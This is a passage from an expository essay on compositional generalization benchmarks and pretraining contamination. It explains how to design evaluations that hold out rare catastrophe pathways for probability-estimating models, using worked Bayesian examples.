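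Redhardt and colleagues also tested whether a simple linear calculation could recover which modules a task used from a network's internal signals. It could in networks that succeeded, but often couldn't in those that failed, even when the input had explicitly listed the modules. Similarly, four image generators were more successful at drawing scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt when the parts of the scene were easier to recover from their internal signals. This is a correlation, but the same test might help researchers find out whether an estimator has represented a pathway's links at all.

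### What a pretrained model may already have met

A benchmark's designer controls only the benchmark's own training set. Pretraining can undo a holdout in three ways, which need different remedies.

| What the general data may contain | Example from COGS | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test items themselves | "The baby liked the hedgehog", with its logical form | Test items written after pretraining |
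| The held-out word in other text | A story in which someone feeds a hedgehog | An invented word |
| The held-out structure | "The cake on the table burned", in any novel | An invented grammar |

SCAN and COGS have been public for years, so a model pretrained on recent web text may have been trained on their commands and answers. Outsiders can seldom check, because many developers don't publish their training data, and the data that is published is too large to search thoroughly for paraphrases. New test items remove this problem but not the other two. A new sentence about feeding a hedgehog still uses "hedgehog" as an object, which ordinary English often does too.

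*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) measured the effect of the held-out words in COGS by replacing each one with a made-up string. "Emma liked the hedgehog" became "Emma liked the bahufowu", and the logical forms were changed to match. The strings varied in length, and some alternated consonants and vowels while others were random. Kim and colleagues searched T5's pretraining text to confirm that none of the strings occurred in it. T5 splits an unfamiliar string into short pieces that are already in its vocabulary.

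In a second version, they replaced each held-out word with a new symbol that they added to T5's vocabulary after pretraining, so T5 had no familiar word pieces to build on. They set each symbol's list of numbers either at random or close to the average of the lists for existing words.

Kim and colleagues added a test that puts the held-out words in new sentences but familiar positions, as in "The bahufowu ate the donut" after training on "The bahufowu ate the cake". It measures how hard the words are to handle when their position isn't new. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a T5 with a few hundred million parameters.

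| Held-out words | All COGS cases | Lexical cases only | Same words, familiar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Made-up strings | 64.2 to 69.2 | 74.0 to 79.8 | 69.9 to 78.3 |
| New symbols, random numbers | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New symbols, near-average numbers | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |

Made-up strings lowered the overall score by 14 to 19 percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier results overestimated how well pretrained models generalize. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) repeated the comparison and found that pretrained models did much worse with replaced words, while models without pretraining did not.

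In the last column, though, T5 did no better with the strings in familiar positions than in new ones, so the new positions don't seem to have caused the drop. T5 may have done worse because the strings are hard to copy, or because it saw only one training sentence about each. The drop shows that familiarity with the words had helped T5, but not that T5 had relied on having seen them in the held-out positions.

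T5's difficulty with new positions was clearer when the tests used new symbols. When the symbols had random starting numbers, T5 scored 79.3 per cent in familiar positions and 36.8 per cent in new ones. It could produce the symbols, since about 97 per cent of its answers to the lexical cases contained at least one. A system that applied rules regardless of the particular word would have done about equally well with real words, strings and symbols.

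However, this condition may be unfair to pretrained models in another way, because their layers have adapted to a vocabulary that doesn't include the new symbols. The smallest T5 scored 74.9 per cent with new symbols and no pretraining, but 27.9 per cent after full pretraining. The decline wasn't steady, as the score dropped to 51.6 per cent after pretraining on 50 million words and word pieces but was 78.7 per cent after 100 million. This is evidence that pretraining can make a model worse at using wholly new symbols, but it doesn't show how much leaks raised the original scores.

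Leaked English words can't account for the whole benefit of pretraining either. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on computer code, also did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Code is an imperfect control because its names and comments contain English words. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered the scores, so the pretraining data had to resemble the task in some way.

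Using made-up words doesn't prevent a pretrained model from having already seen the held-out structures. COGS keeps subjects with prepositional phrases, such as "the cake on the table", out of its training set, but they are common in English. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compare an easy COGS case with a hard one in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* reports that they found pretrained language models had no trouble with these subjects, presumably because the models already knew the structure.

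Yet T5's pretraining data must have included such subjects many times, and T5 scored zero on them when Yao and Koller fine-tuned it on COGS. A model that has learned a structure in English may still be unable to write it in a new notation. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the structure was new to the model, nor does a high score prove that the model worked it out from the benchmark.

In the original split, the network had never trained on "hedgehog" as an object, so if it interpreted "The baby liked the hedgehog" correctly, it must have combined what it knew about hedgehogs with what it knew about objects. A pretrained network may already have seen "hedgehog" as an object, so a correct interpretation no longer supports that inference. Kim and colleagues compare the problem to a 1958 experiment in which children who saw a picture of an invented creature called a "wug" could say that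 two of them were "wugs". If the creature had been a slug, the children might have remembered the word "slugs", and their answers would not have been evidence that they knew a rule for plurals.

One way to avoid contamination is to train a model from scratch, which gives full control over what it has seen. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) took this approach with small Transformers on SCAN-like commands. However, the method provides little evidence about large pretrained models.

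A high score from a pretrained model can still show a useful ability. T5 had to learn COGS's notation during fine-tuning, and it then wrote correct formulas for words that appeared in only one or a few training examples. Kim and colleagues regard this as a different research question, which is whether a model can adapt to a new task when some words appear in few contexts in that task's data. That question is the one that matters for many practical purposes. T5's scores with made-up strings were also competitive with those of some systems designed for compositional generalization.

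A pretrained disaster estimator would raise the same issue. It might give a sensible probability to the route from drought to supplier failure to water failure because its pretraining text described a chemical plant that closed in a dry summer. Learning about the danger this way wouldn't make the estimator a worse guardrail against it. But its success would be weak evidence about how it would treat a route to disaster that nobody has described.

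## When the training data are enough to infer what was held out

Pretraining can reveal too much about a held-out item, but a benchmark's own training set can also contain too little information to infer the right answer. When it does, a wrong answer isn't evidence of a weak model, because a better model couldn't have inferred the right answer from that data either. Before counting a low score against a model, a designer therefore needs to know what a perfect learner could have inferred from the same data.

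### A learner that looks everything up

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, give a condition that designers can use to check whether the training data are enough to infer what was held out. They describe a problem as a tree with the inputs at the bottom, where each higher node applies a function to the values just below it and passes the result up. Their baseline learner is given the shape of the tree and the correct value at every node for each training example. For each function, it keeps a table of the arguments it has seen and their results. It solves a new example by looking up each step in these tables, and it has no answer if a step is missing. A training set is fair if this learner gets the whole task right.

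Their small example has eight sentences of the form "A implies B". A is "true" or "false", and B is "true" or "false" preceded by "not" or a word that changes nothing, written here as "indeed". Four of the eight sentences are enough for training.

| Training sentence | What "implies" receives |
|---|---|
| True implies indeed false | True, false |
| True implies not false | True, true |
| False implies not true | False, false |
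| False implies indeed true | False, true |

The training data cover "not" and "indeed" with both truth values and "implies" with all four pairs of truth values. The learner can therefore work out "true implies not true" without having seen it, because "not true" evaluates to "false" and the data give the value of "true implies false".

A fair task can still be hard. Geiger and colleagues built a fair dataset in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The lookup learner solved it completely. Four standard networks scored between 47 and 54 per cent, although one had reached 98 per cent on its training data. The best network, whose structure copied the tree, scored 90 per cent. The training data were sufficient, so these failures were due to the networks. Every network failed when the researchers stopped supplying the intermediate values,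 but by their own definition the task was then no longer fair.

In the invented world with 48 pathways, the route from drought to supplier failure to water failure passes the test because both of its links occur in other pathways, but only if the training records mention the supplier. If a record lists only a drought and then a water failure, the lookup learner has nothing to enter for the step between them. If the designer removes the link between drought and supplier failure from the training data altogether, the table lacks that link and the holdout fails the test.

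### Two cases from COGS

In one lexical case in COGS, the name "Paula" appears in training only as an isolated word with its meaning, and the test uses it as a subject or an object. Other names appear in both positions in training. In the structural case described earlier, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training and are subjects in the test.

Read literally, the lookup condition rejects both, because the tables have no entry for a sentence with Paula as its subject. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio and colleagues apply it less literally, allowing a function to receive a new argument if the argument's logical form has the same shape as those in training. Paula then passes, because her name's logical form has the same shape as any other name's. "The cake on the plate" fails, because its logical form has an extra term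 linking the cake to the plate, and no subject in training has such a term.

Whether the training data are enough therefore depends on which things count as the same. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) examines which items in COGS a learner would have to treat as identical for the training data to justify each new combination. The researchers supply these equivalences themselves, so the analysis doesn't show whether a network would find them. Similarly, a disaster estimator can fill the gap in the drought pathway if it treats a supplier failure as one kind of event whatever the cause, but not if it treats "supplier failure after a drought" as a separate kind.

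### The dispute over the structural case

Jabbar and colleagues argue that the name case is well posed and the phrase case is not. In the name case, a model has to infer only that Paula belongs with the other names, and it can learn the rest from them. They tested this by damaging each source of evidence in turn. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a small Transformer trained from scratch on ReCOGS, the revised version of COGS.

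| Change to the training data | Paula as subject | Paula as object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 81 |
| Paula's meaning has the form of a verb's | 3 | 19 |
| No name ever appears as a subject | 22 | 40 |

The last row recreates the structural case with names, by leaving one position without any names in training. But accuracy on objects also halved, even though names still appeared as objects in training, so the missing position can't be the only reason for the drop.

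They also repaired the phrase case by adding subjects with "beside" phrases to the training data, which raised accuracy from 4 to 87 per cent. A pretrained T5, which had probably learned the structure from English, reached 76 per cent without the added examples. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the original data leave the right answer ambiguous, or even count against it, since the absence of such phrases from subjects in training is some evidence that they can't occur there.

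Mechanism holdouts can mislead a learner in this way too. Suppose a designer deletes every case in which a drought caused the supplier to fail and the water was then cut off, but leaves 100 cases in which the supplier failed after a drought and the water kept running. If such failures actually cut off the water one time in 25, a run of 100 without harm would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. A careful learner would therefore infer that supplier failures are less dangerous after droughts, and more training data would make it more confident in this mistake.

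Moisio and colleagues reply that the experiments show that the phrase case is harder than the name case, but not that it is ill posed. Adding "beside" turns it into a lexical case, in which the network only has to treat "in" and "on" like "beside". They also point out that Geiger and colleagues define a property "sufficient for fairness" but then call it a minimal requirement, which is inconsistent. If the property is only sufficient, a training set that lacks it may still be fair.

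Their own results on type diversity are the best evidence for this reply. With more varied noun phrases, Transformers reached 92 per cent on the phrase case, even though no training subject contained a prepositional phrase. Those training sets fail the lookup condition, so the condition can't be necessary. But the original COGS data are less varied, and may fit a rule about objects just as well as a rule about noun phrases in general. Some kinds of variation also don't help. Lake and Baroni's 2023 method, which varied the meanings of words, still scored zero on the structural cases of COGS, according to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025).

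Moisio and colleagues also note that people can follow a sentence whose subject is a long clause about what a hedgehog ate and where it slept, even if they have never met that exact structure. But those people know far more English than COGS contains. Even young children hear some subjects with prepositional phrases. Kim and Linzen found 13 in a collection of speech addressed to children, compared with more than 100 such objects.

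*Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language* (Kim and Smolensky, 2024) provides a fairer comparison. Adults learned an invented language of eight words from 20 sentences, each paired with a short video of moving shapes. A word for "blue" appeared only with grammatical objects. Of 68 people, 26 learned the language well enough to describe every repeated scene correctly, and those 26 produced the expected new structure in 88 per cent of the scenes with a blue subject. Since English also allows "the blue star" as a subject, a second experiment gave the word the meaning "cracked by the collision", which English can't normally express with an adjective on the subject. In that experiment, 55 of 112 people learned the language, and those 55 produced the new structure 68 per cent of the time.

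Jabbar and colleagues object that adults doing the task have already used language all their lives, and that people in the second experiment may have meant "the broken circle", which is ordinary English. The analysis also excluded more than half of the participants because they hadn't learned the language. The results are still good evidence that adults tend to extend a modifier to new positions when the data don't show whether it can appear there. Kim and Smolensky see finding such tendencies as the purpose of the test, so they don't consider ambiguous training data a flaw.

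A designer of mechanism holdouts should therefore report whether the lookup learner could have solved each one. If it could, a low score means that the model didn't use evidence it had. If it couldn't, the score shows which generalization the model favors when the training data don't determine the answer, and the designer needs a separate argument that a different generalization would have been better.

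### Rules with exceptions

Extending a rule is not always right. Kim and Linzen point out that English speakers say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "give" allows both patterns. Jabbar and colleagues give another example, the adjective "asleep", which can follow a noun, as in "the cat is asleep", but can't precede it. COGS tests only verbs that follow the pattern, so it wouldn't penalize a model that extended every pattern to every verb.

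A learner that has seen a new verb in only one pattern can't tell whether it behaves like "give" or like "donate". COGS accepts only one answer, but a model that estimates probabilities can express the uncertainty. Suppose one in ten known pathways in the invented world is blocked, perhaps because a town keeps an emergency stock of chemicals for dry years. A model that doesn't know whether the drought pathway is blocked should estimate its probability as 0.9 × 0.0002 = 0.00018. A test containing only open pathways would favour a model that multiplies the link probabilities without allowing for blockages.

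### When seen combinations determine unseen ones

Researchers have also proved theorems about when a model that fits its training data must be right about new combinations. They call this *identifiability*: the data leave only one possible answer. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied images made by drawing two shapes separately and laying one over the other. They write such a process as

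f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each φₖ turns the properties zₖ of one part into its contribution, and C combines the contributions.

Their theorem has three main assumptions, besides technical ones about smoothness. Every version of every part in the test must appear somewhere in training. The parts must also appear in enough different combinations to reveal what each contributes. For example, a model can't learn what the left half of a shape looks like if another shape always covers that half. Finally, the model must combine the parts the same way the real process does, so C must be known in advance.

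The last assumption made a large difference in their experiments. They trained networks on images in which one shape kept its basic form while the other varied, then tested them on all combinations. They scored the networks by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on the kinds of image it had trained on and −0.50 over all combinations. A network trained on the same data but with the right C built in scored 0.96 and 0.95.

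The theorem concerns quantities that vary smoothly, which a list of four triggers does not, but similar reasoning works in the invented world. If the probability of a pathway is the product of its links, three known pathways determine a fourth:

P(drought, supplier, water) = P(drought, supplier, blackout) × P(storm, supplier, water) / P(storm, supplier, blackout).

With made-up values of 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.001 on the right, the answer is 0.0002. The model can calculate this without the strength of each link, but the calculation assumes that a supplier failure has the same effects whatever caused it. That assumption is false if the drought has also emptied the reservoirs.

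*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that allows for such interactions. In its model, a mechanism produces each hidden feature of an image from that feature's direct causes. A new combination can be inferred if, for every feature, the values of its direct causes have already occurred together in some training example. Different examples can cover different features. Someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can imagine it by combining the tail they have seen on other peacocks with the way chickens use their beaks to pick up rice. The condition is easier to meet when each feature has few direct causes. Like Geiger and colleagues, Kong and colleagues sometimes overstate their condition. Their commentary says "if and only if", but the theorem proves only "if".

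For the emptied reservoirs, this condition means that if water failure depends on both the supplier and the reservoirs, the designer should look for a supplier failure in the training data that happened while the reservoirs were low. They could have been low because of a leaking dam rather than a drought. The model must also be able to recover the hidden features from what it observes. Kong and colleagues prove this possible only under further assumptions, including that the observations preserve enough information about those features.

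These theorems describe what a learner could infer. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured what networks actually inferred without any record of the intermediate steps. The basic task has the form f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), with both functions chosen at random. If two pairs (x₁, x₂) give the same final result when combined with the same x₃, a learner has some evidence that the pairs are interchangeable. The *coverage* of a training set is everything a learner can reach from it by swapping such pairs.

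With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, a small GPT-2 model stayed at chance, about 2 per cent, on items outside the coverage. On items inside the coverage, accuracy depended on how many shared contexts supported a swap, and items with only one or two such contexts lagged even after long training. Chang and colleagues note that a learner could go beyond coverage by using a general property of a function or by noticing that the same operation recurs at several steps. They deliberately used random functions to remove both kinds of help.

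In another version, x₂ affected the result both through f₁ and directly, as a drought might both make the supplier fail and empty the reservoirs. The network didn't fully generalize within the usual training time, even when it trained on nearly every available combination, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did not do noticeably better. Training for far longer raised accuracy to 96 per cent, but the network still represented the same intermediate state differently for each value of x₂. Training it to write out the intermediate state helped but did not remove the problem.

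### Five kinds of holdout

The table orders holdouts by how much a learner can still infer.

| What the designer holds out | Example in the invented world | What a learner can still infer | Benchmark splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new pairing of known mechanisms | Drought, supplier failure, water failure | The probability, if each link works the same way everywhere | Red cubes in CLEVR-CoGenT, MCD splits of CFQ, "pull while spinning" in gSCAN |
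| A known mechanism in a new role | A blackout, always an end state in training, starts a chain | The probability, if the blackout acts like a known trigger | Phrases that move to subject position in COGS |
| A longer chain | One disaster sets off another, which sets off a third | The probability, if the same links apply at every stage | The length split of SCAN, nesting in COGS |
| A mechanism seen once | A single drought that brought down the supplier | That the link exists, and roughly how strong it is | "Jump" in SCAN, "cautiously" in gSCAN with one example |
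| A mechanism never seen | A solar storm, in a world with no record of one | That unknown mechanisms may exist | None |

Some splits belong in two rows. In COGS, for instance, "hedgehog" occurs in a single training sentence and then appears in a new role at test time. The rows are also not in order of difficulty for models, since many networks that had nearly solved "jump" failed on SCAN's length split.

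A learner can infer a longer chain only if it assumes that a rule can apply to its own results. Moisio and colleagues count both the nesting cases and the phrase case in COGS as unfair by the lookup condition. But when scored on grammatical types, the parser that Wei trained without hand-written rules solved both nesting cases, which only repeat an operation it had learned, and failed completely on the phrase case. It showed the same contrast on SLOG.

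One example of "jump" in the benchmarks fully determines the word's meaning, but seeing a catastrophe mechanism once leaves its probability very uncertain. If the record contains 100 droughts and the supplier failed because of one of them, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability that a drought causes the supplier to fail runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent. The upper end is about 200 times the lower, and that uncertainty carries over to any estimate for the whole pathway.

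No benchmark covers a mechanism that a learner has never seen. CLEVR-CoGenT shows every colour and shape in training. SCAN, COGS and gSCAN give at least one example of every held-out word, and CFQ's MCD splits hold out only combinations of rules. The nearest exceptions, the high variable numbers in deeply nested COGS sentences, are unseen symbols for a familiar idea. The designers had good reason for this limit, since each test item needs one right answer. Wiedemer and colleagues don't regard a problem with an unseen part as compositional, and Geiger and colleagues reject an earlier logic test as unfair because it held out every example of one function.

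Nobody could infer from the record that solar storms burn out transformers, but the question is still fair because a forecaster can set aside some probability for water failures from causes not on the list. The record gives some guidance on how much. The forecaster should set aside more if a tenth of past disasters came from previously unrecorded mechanisms than if no new mechanism had appeared for a thousand simulated years. This probability has to cover all unknown causes together, because a model has no basis for dividing it among disasters it can't describe. A test of this kind therefore needs a different scoring method from a test of the drought pathway.

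## Building a test that holds out a catastrophe pathway

Even when a pathway satisfies the lookup condition, the test can mislead if the designer removes the pathway from the training data in the wrong way. The simplest method, deleting every year in which the disaster happened, leads even a perfect learner to the wrong answer. In the invented world with 48 pathways, the designer wants to hold out the route from drought to water failure through the failure of a shared supplier, while leaving enough evidence to estimate its probability.

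### What to remove and what to keep

A new pairing of known mechanisms, like the red cubes in CLEVR-CoGenT, is the easiest of the five kinds of holdout to interpret. For this kind of holdout, the training data should include droughts that make the supplier fail and end in a blackout. It should also include storms, software faults and strikes that make the supplier fail and cut off the water. Every record should name the supplier, as the lookup condition requires.

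If the designer removes every trace of a mechanism from the training data, a low score is weak evidence against any particular model. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied systems with several *basins of attraction*, which are sets of starting conditions that lead to the same long-run behaviour. A simulated nerve cell, for example, may settle into rest from some starting conditions and fire repeatedly from others. They held out whole basins and proved that general-purpose networks usually can't reconstruct the behaviour there without built-in knowledge of the system. Similar networks did well when the training data covered every basin. Removing every trace of a catastrophe mechanism sets a model much the same problem as holding out a whole basin.

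The test also needs a control like the spheres in CLEVR-CoGenT, such as the pathway from storm to overload to blackout. Removing data may hurt performance simply because the model has less to learn from, and a weather experiment shows how to check for this. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, on different versions of the records from 1979 to 2015. They tested it on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

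| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, with all strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| The quarter of the data with strong tropical cyclones (roughly Category 3 to 5) | Much too weak |
| Strong cyclones in one ocean only | In that ocean, better than with none anywhere, but worse than with the full data |

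The first row shows that the network could learn to forecast such storms when it had examples. The second row shows that having less data did not cause the failure in the third. All versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so a test of general accuracy would have missed the difference. The designer of a mechanism holdout should likewise train one model with the pathway left in and another with the same number of years removed at random.

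### Why deleting the disasters misleads a perfect learner

This calculation is not from the benchmark literature, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that drought and supplier failure coincide in 1 per cent of years, and that the water fails in 20 per cent of those years. A simulation of 100,000 years then contains about 1,000 coincidences, of which about 200 end in disaster. If the designer deletes those 200 years and trains a model on the rest, the training record still contains about 800 coincidences, all harmless.

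Consider a learner that uses Bayes' rule and starts with a uniform prior, which means that it treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n coincidences with k disasters, its estimate of the chance of disaster in the next one is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

With no disasters in 800 coincidences, this is 1/802, or about 0.00125. The true figure is 0.2, some 160 times higher.

The learner's answer is right given its data. If the chance of disaster were 20 per cent, the probability of 800 harmless coincidences in a row would be 0.8⁸⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁷⁷. The test is at fault because it would give a better score to a model that ignored this evidence and answered 20 per cent.

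A longer simulation makes the problem worse. A million simulated years would leave 8,000 harmless coincidences, and the learner's estimate would be 1,600 times too low. The deletion also makes the coincidences look rarer, since it removes a fifth of them. In the original simulation, the learner would expect the whole pathway to occur about once in 100,000 years, when it occurs once in 500 years.

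Something similar may have affected the cyclone experiment. FourCastNet learns from runs of consecutive weather states, so when Sun and colleagues removed a moment when tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, they also had to remove the two six-hour steps before it. The remaining data included storms that approached this threshold and stayed weak, but not the steps in which other storms crossed it.

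In the network's forecasts, storms strengthened much more slowly once they neared the threshold. When the network started from a storm already past the threshold, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. They may be right, but the network could instead have learned from the edited record that tropical storms stop strengthening near the threshold.

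### Removing the coincidences or shortening the record

One remedy is to delete all 1,000 years in which drought and supplier failure coincide, including the harmless ones. The learner then has no false evidence about what happens when the two coincide, and it can use supplier failures with other causes to estimate the chance that the water fails.

But this remedy moves the error to an earlier step. Suppose that droughts happen in one year in ten and cause the supplier to fail one time in ten, so that both happen in the same 1 per cent of years. The edited record has 9,000 droughts, none of which harmed the supplier. A learner with a uniform prior would estimate the chance that a drought causes the supplier to fail at 1/9,002, about 900 times too low. The remedy therefore works only if the question states that the drought and the supplier failure have both happened and asks how likely a water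 failure is. It also removes the pathways from drought through supplier failure to a blackout or a hospital closure, so it holds out more than the designer may have intended.

The other remedy is to use a record so short that the coincidence may be missing by chance. The probability that the coincidence doesn't occur in 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Nobody has deleted anything from such a record, and 50 years without the coincidence are only weak evidence that it can't happen. The table compares the methods for a learner with uniform priors.

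| Training record | Coincidences in it | Estimated chance of water failure after a coincidence | Estimated chance of the whole pathway per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years without the disasters | 800, all harmless | 0.00125 | 0.00001 |
| 100,000 years without the coincidences | None | 0.5 | 0.000005 |
| 50 unedited years | None | 0.5 | 0.0096 |
| *True values* | | *0.2* | *0.002* |

The value of 0.5 is the average of the uniform prior, because these records have no coincidences to learn from. A learner could instead use 0.2, based on other supplier failures, which cut off the water 20 per cent of the time. Its estimate for the whole pathway would then be about 0.004 with the short record, or twice the true value, but still about 1,000 times too low with the coincidences deleted.

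Short records contain little evidence about anything. A fifty-year record includes about five droughts, and the other pathways may be missing from it too. The designer could add longer records of events that don't involve drought, or give the model the strengths of some of the links.

Filtering short records can also bias the training data. Suppose a simulation produces 2,000 records of 50 years each from the same world, and the designer discards every record with a coincidence. The roughly 1,210 remaining records cover about 60,500 years without a coincidence, so a model trained on all of them will again learn that coincidences almost never happen. The designer should instead draw records from many worlds with different probabilities, keep every record in the training data, and use those without a coincidence as test cases. Selecting test cases this way is harmless because it depends only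 on information in the record given to the model, which the model's estimate should already take into account.

Designers can also avoid deletion by training a model under conditions in which the disaster can't happen. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) did this in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* with a simulated food chain of plants or other resources, consumers and predators. The predator population fluctuates indefinitely if the environment's capacity, a parameter in the simulation, is below about 0.99976, and eventually dies out if it is above that value. The models were trained at capacities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and tested at 1.0.

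Transformers forecast the familiar conditions accurately, but at 1.0 they predicted that the fluctuations would continue. The researchers also tested them on a power system, a model of laser light and an equation for chaotic patterns in space. They ran each experiment 50 times, and no version of the Transformer predicted a collapse in any of the four systems. Reservoir computing, which trains only an output layer on top of a fixed random network, did predict the collapses. Like the lookup learner's success, this shows that the training conditions held enough information to predict the held-out outcome.

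Transformers did better in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), by Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues. Their model, TipPFN, estimates how close a system is to a *tipping point*, where it changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. Every training system tipped because a slow change in conditions eventually made its stable state disappear. Some test systems instead tipped because conditions changed too fast for them to keep up. On average across 14 systems, including climate, engineering and biological ones, TipPFN gave earlier and more accurate warnings than standard statistical indicators and previous neural networks.

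The two results are compatible. The Transformers in the food-chain experiment trained on one system at three settings, while TipPFN trained on about 120,000 randomly generated systems. TipPFN's training also included systems approaching a tipping point, and its task was to recognize when another system was approaching one, not to simulate what came next. TipPFN's evaluation is one of the closest existing tests to a mechanism holdout, but it measures how well a model separates systems that will tip from those that won't, and a model could do this well while giving probabilities of tipping that are far too low.

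### How many similar pathways, and how similar

Three other triggers can bring down the supplier in the invented world, and the designer should vary the number of these triggers while keeping the amount of data fixed. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, adding verbs to SCAN without adding data raised accuracy on "jump" from almost zero to about 90 per cent.

A similar effect appears in simulated physics. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue videos of objects that fall and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held out ten combinations for the test, and people judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

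| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 30 | 3 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 60 | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |

The six combinations in the first row covered every kind of interaction between two of the eight objects, yet the network trained on them got two-thirds of the new scenes wrong. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the last network also had ten times as much data as the first, and the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A smaller network trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24 per cent of the time, so size mattered as well.

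More data and larger networks didn't help when a ball moved faster or slower than any in training. For a ball in steady motion, a network with 310 million parameters had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range and 0.427 outside it. Kang and colleagues found that the networks imitated the closest training example. After the researchers added mirror-image videos of fast balls to the training data, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction partway, presumably because the closest example was a fast ball going the other way.

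The number of similar cases matters less if they only look similar. In the cyclone experiment, the network learned something about strong Atlantic storms from strong Pacific ones, but little from storms outside the tropics, although these had equally low pressure. Sun and colleagues attribute this to physics, since tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water, while the other storms form from contrasts between warm and cold air.

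A later study suggests that this kind of transfer also helps with real forecasts. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged over the area around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value for that area in the training data was 33. Five days ahead, two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres, and a third, FuXi, predicted less than 33. The researchers found evidence that the models had learned from storms of the same type, with as much rain, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, but none that they had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment's because the researchers did not retrain the models from scratch without the distant storms, which would have been very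 expensive.

Newer weather models are also better at cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. One, FGN, was compared with a leading physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025 and predicted the tracks of about 90 per cent of them better. But the study tested models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how they would do if strong cyclones had been missing from their training data.

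The designer can vary both properties across invented worlds. Some worlds could have many other triggers whose supplier failures affect the water exactly as a drought's would. Others could have just as many triggers, but with supplier failures that last only a few hours and rarely affect the water. A model that does equally well in both kinds of world is probably not using the similar pathways.

### From no examples to many

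The designer should also test models that have seen the held-out pathway a few times, because their results may differ greatly from those of models that have never seen it. In SCAN, adding 16 longer "jump" commands to the training set raised one network's accuracy from about 1 to 78 per cent.

Examples of a probabilistic pathway need more care than examples of a verb. If the designer adds five disasters and no harmless coincidences, a learner with a uniform prior will estimate the chance of water failure at 6/7, or 86 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent, which is the deletion problem in reverse. The designer should instead add coincidences along with whatever followed each one. Five coincidences would typically include one disaster, giving an estimate of 2/7, or 29 per cent. Fifty coincidences would typically include ten disasters, giving 11/52, or 21 per cent.

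These estimates also provide a standard for judging a model's probabilities. If a model still gives a probability near zero after seeing 50 coincidences and ten disasters, it has failed to learn a pathway it has already seen, and the holdout explains little of that failure.

### Cues that give the answer away or hide it

Small details of the format can block a right answer or make one too easy, as the variable numbers in COGS did. The designer should include a control pathway as rare as the held-out one, to check that the model can write such a small probability. The model should also see the causes in different orders, because networks trained on COGS learned that certain terms never come first. The description of the held-out pathway should be about as long as the others, since SCAN networks did best when a test command had the same length as the training commands with the longest answers.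 Even catalogue numbers can be a cue, because a model trained on a list of pathways 1 to 48 with number 31 missing can tell that someone removed it.

Properties that always occur together in training can also mislead a model. Kang and colleagues trained a video network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the object changed into the shape that had its colour in training. A disaster model could make a similar mistake if every drought in its training data struck the same region, since it might predict damage from the region instead of the drought. The training data should therefore include droughts and storms in every region.

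The designer should then work out how well a model could do without combining the links, as the guess rates in gSCAN showed. The test question has to be about the held-out pathway itself, because if all sixteen pathways to water failure are equally likely, a model that ignores that one will underestimate the overall chance of water failure by only 6 per cent.

Even then, copying a similar pathway may be enough to do well on the test. The table compares two worlds with invented annual probabilities. The pathway from storm through supplier failure to blackout has a probability of 0.001 in the first world and 0.01 in the second.

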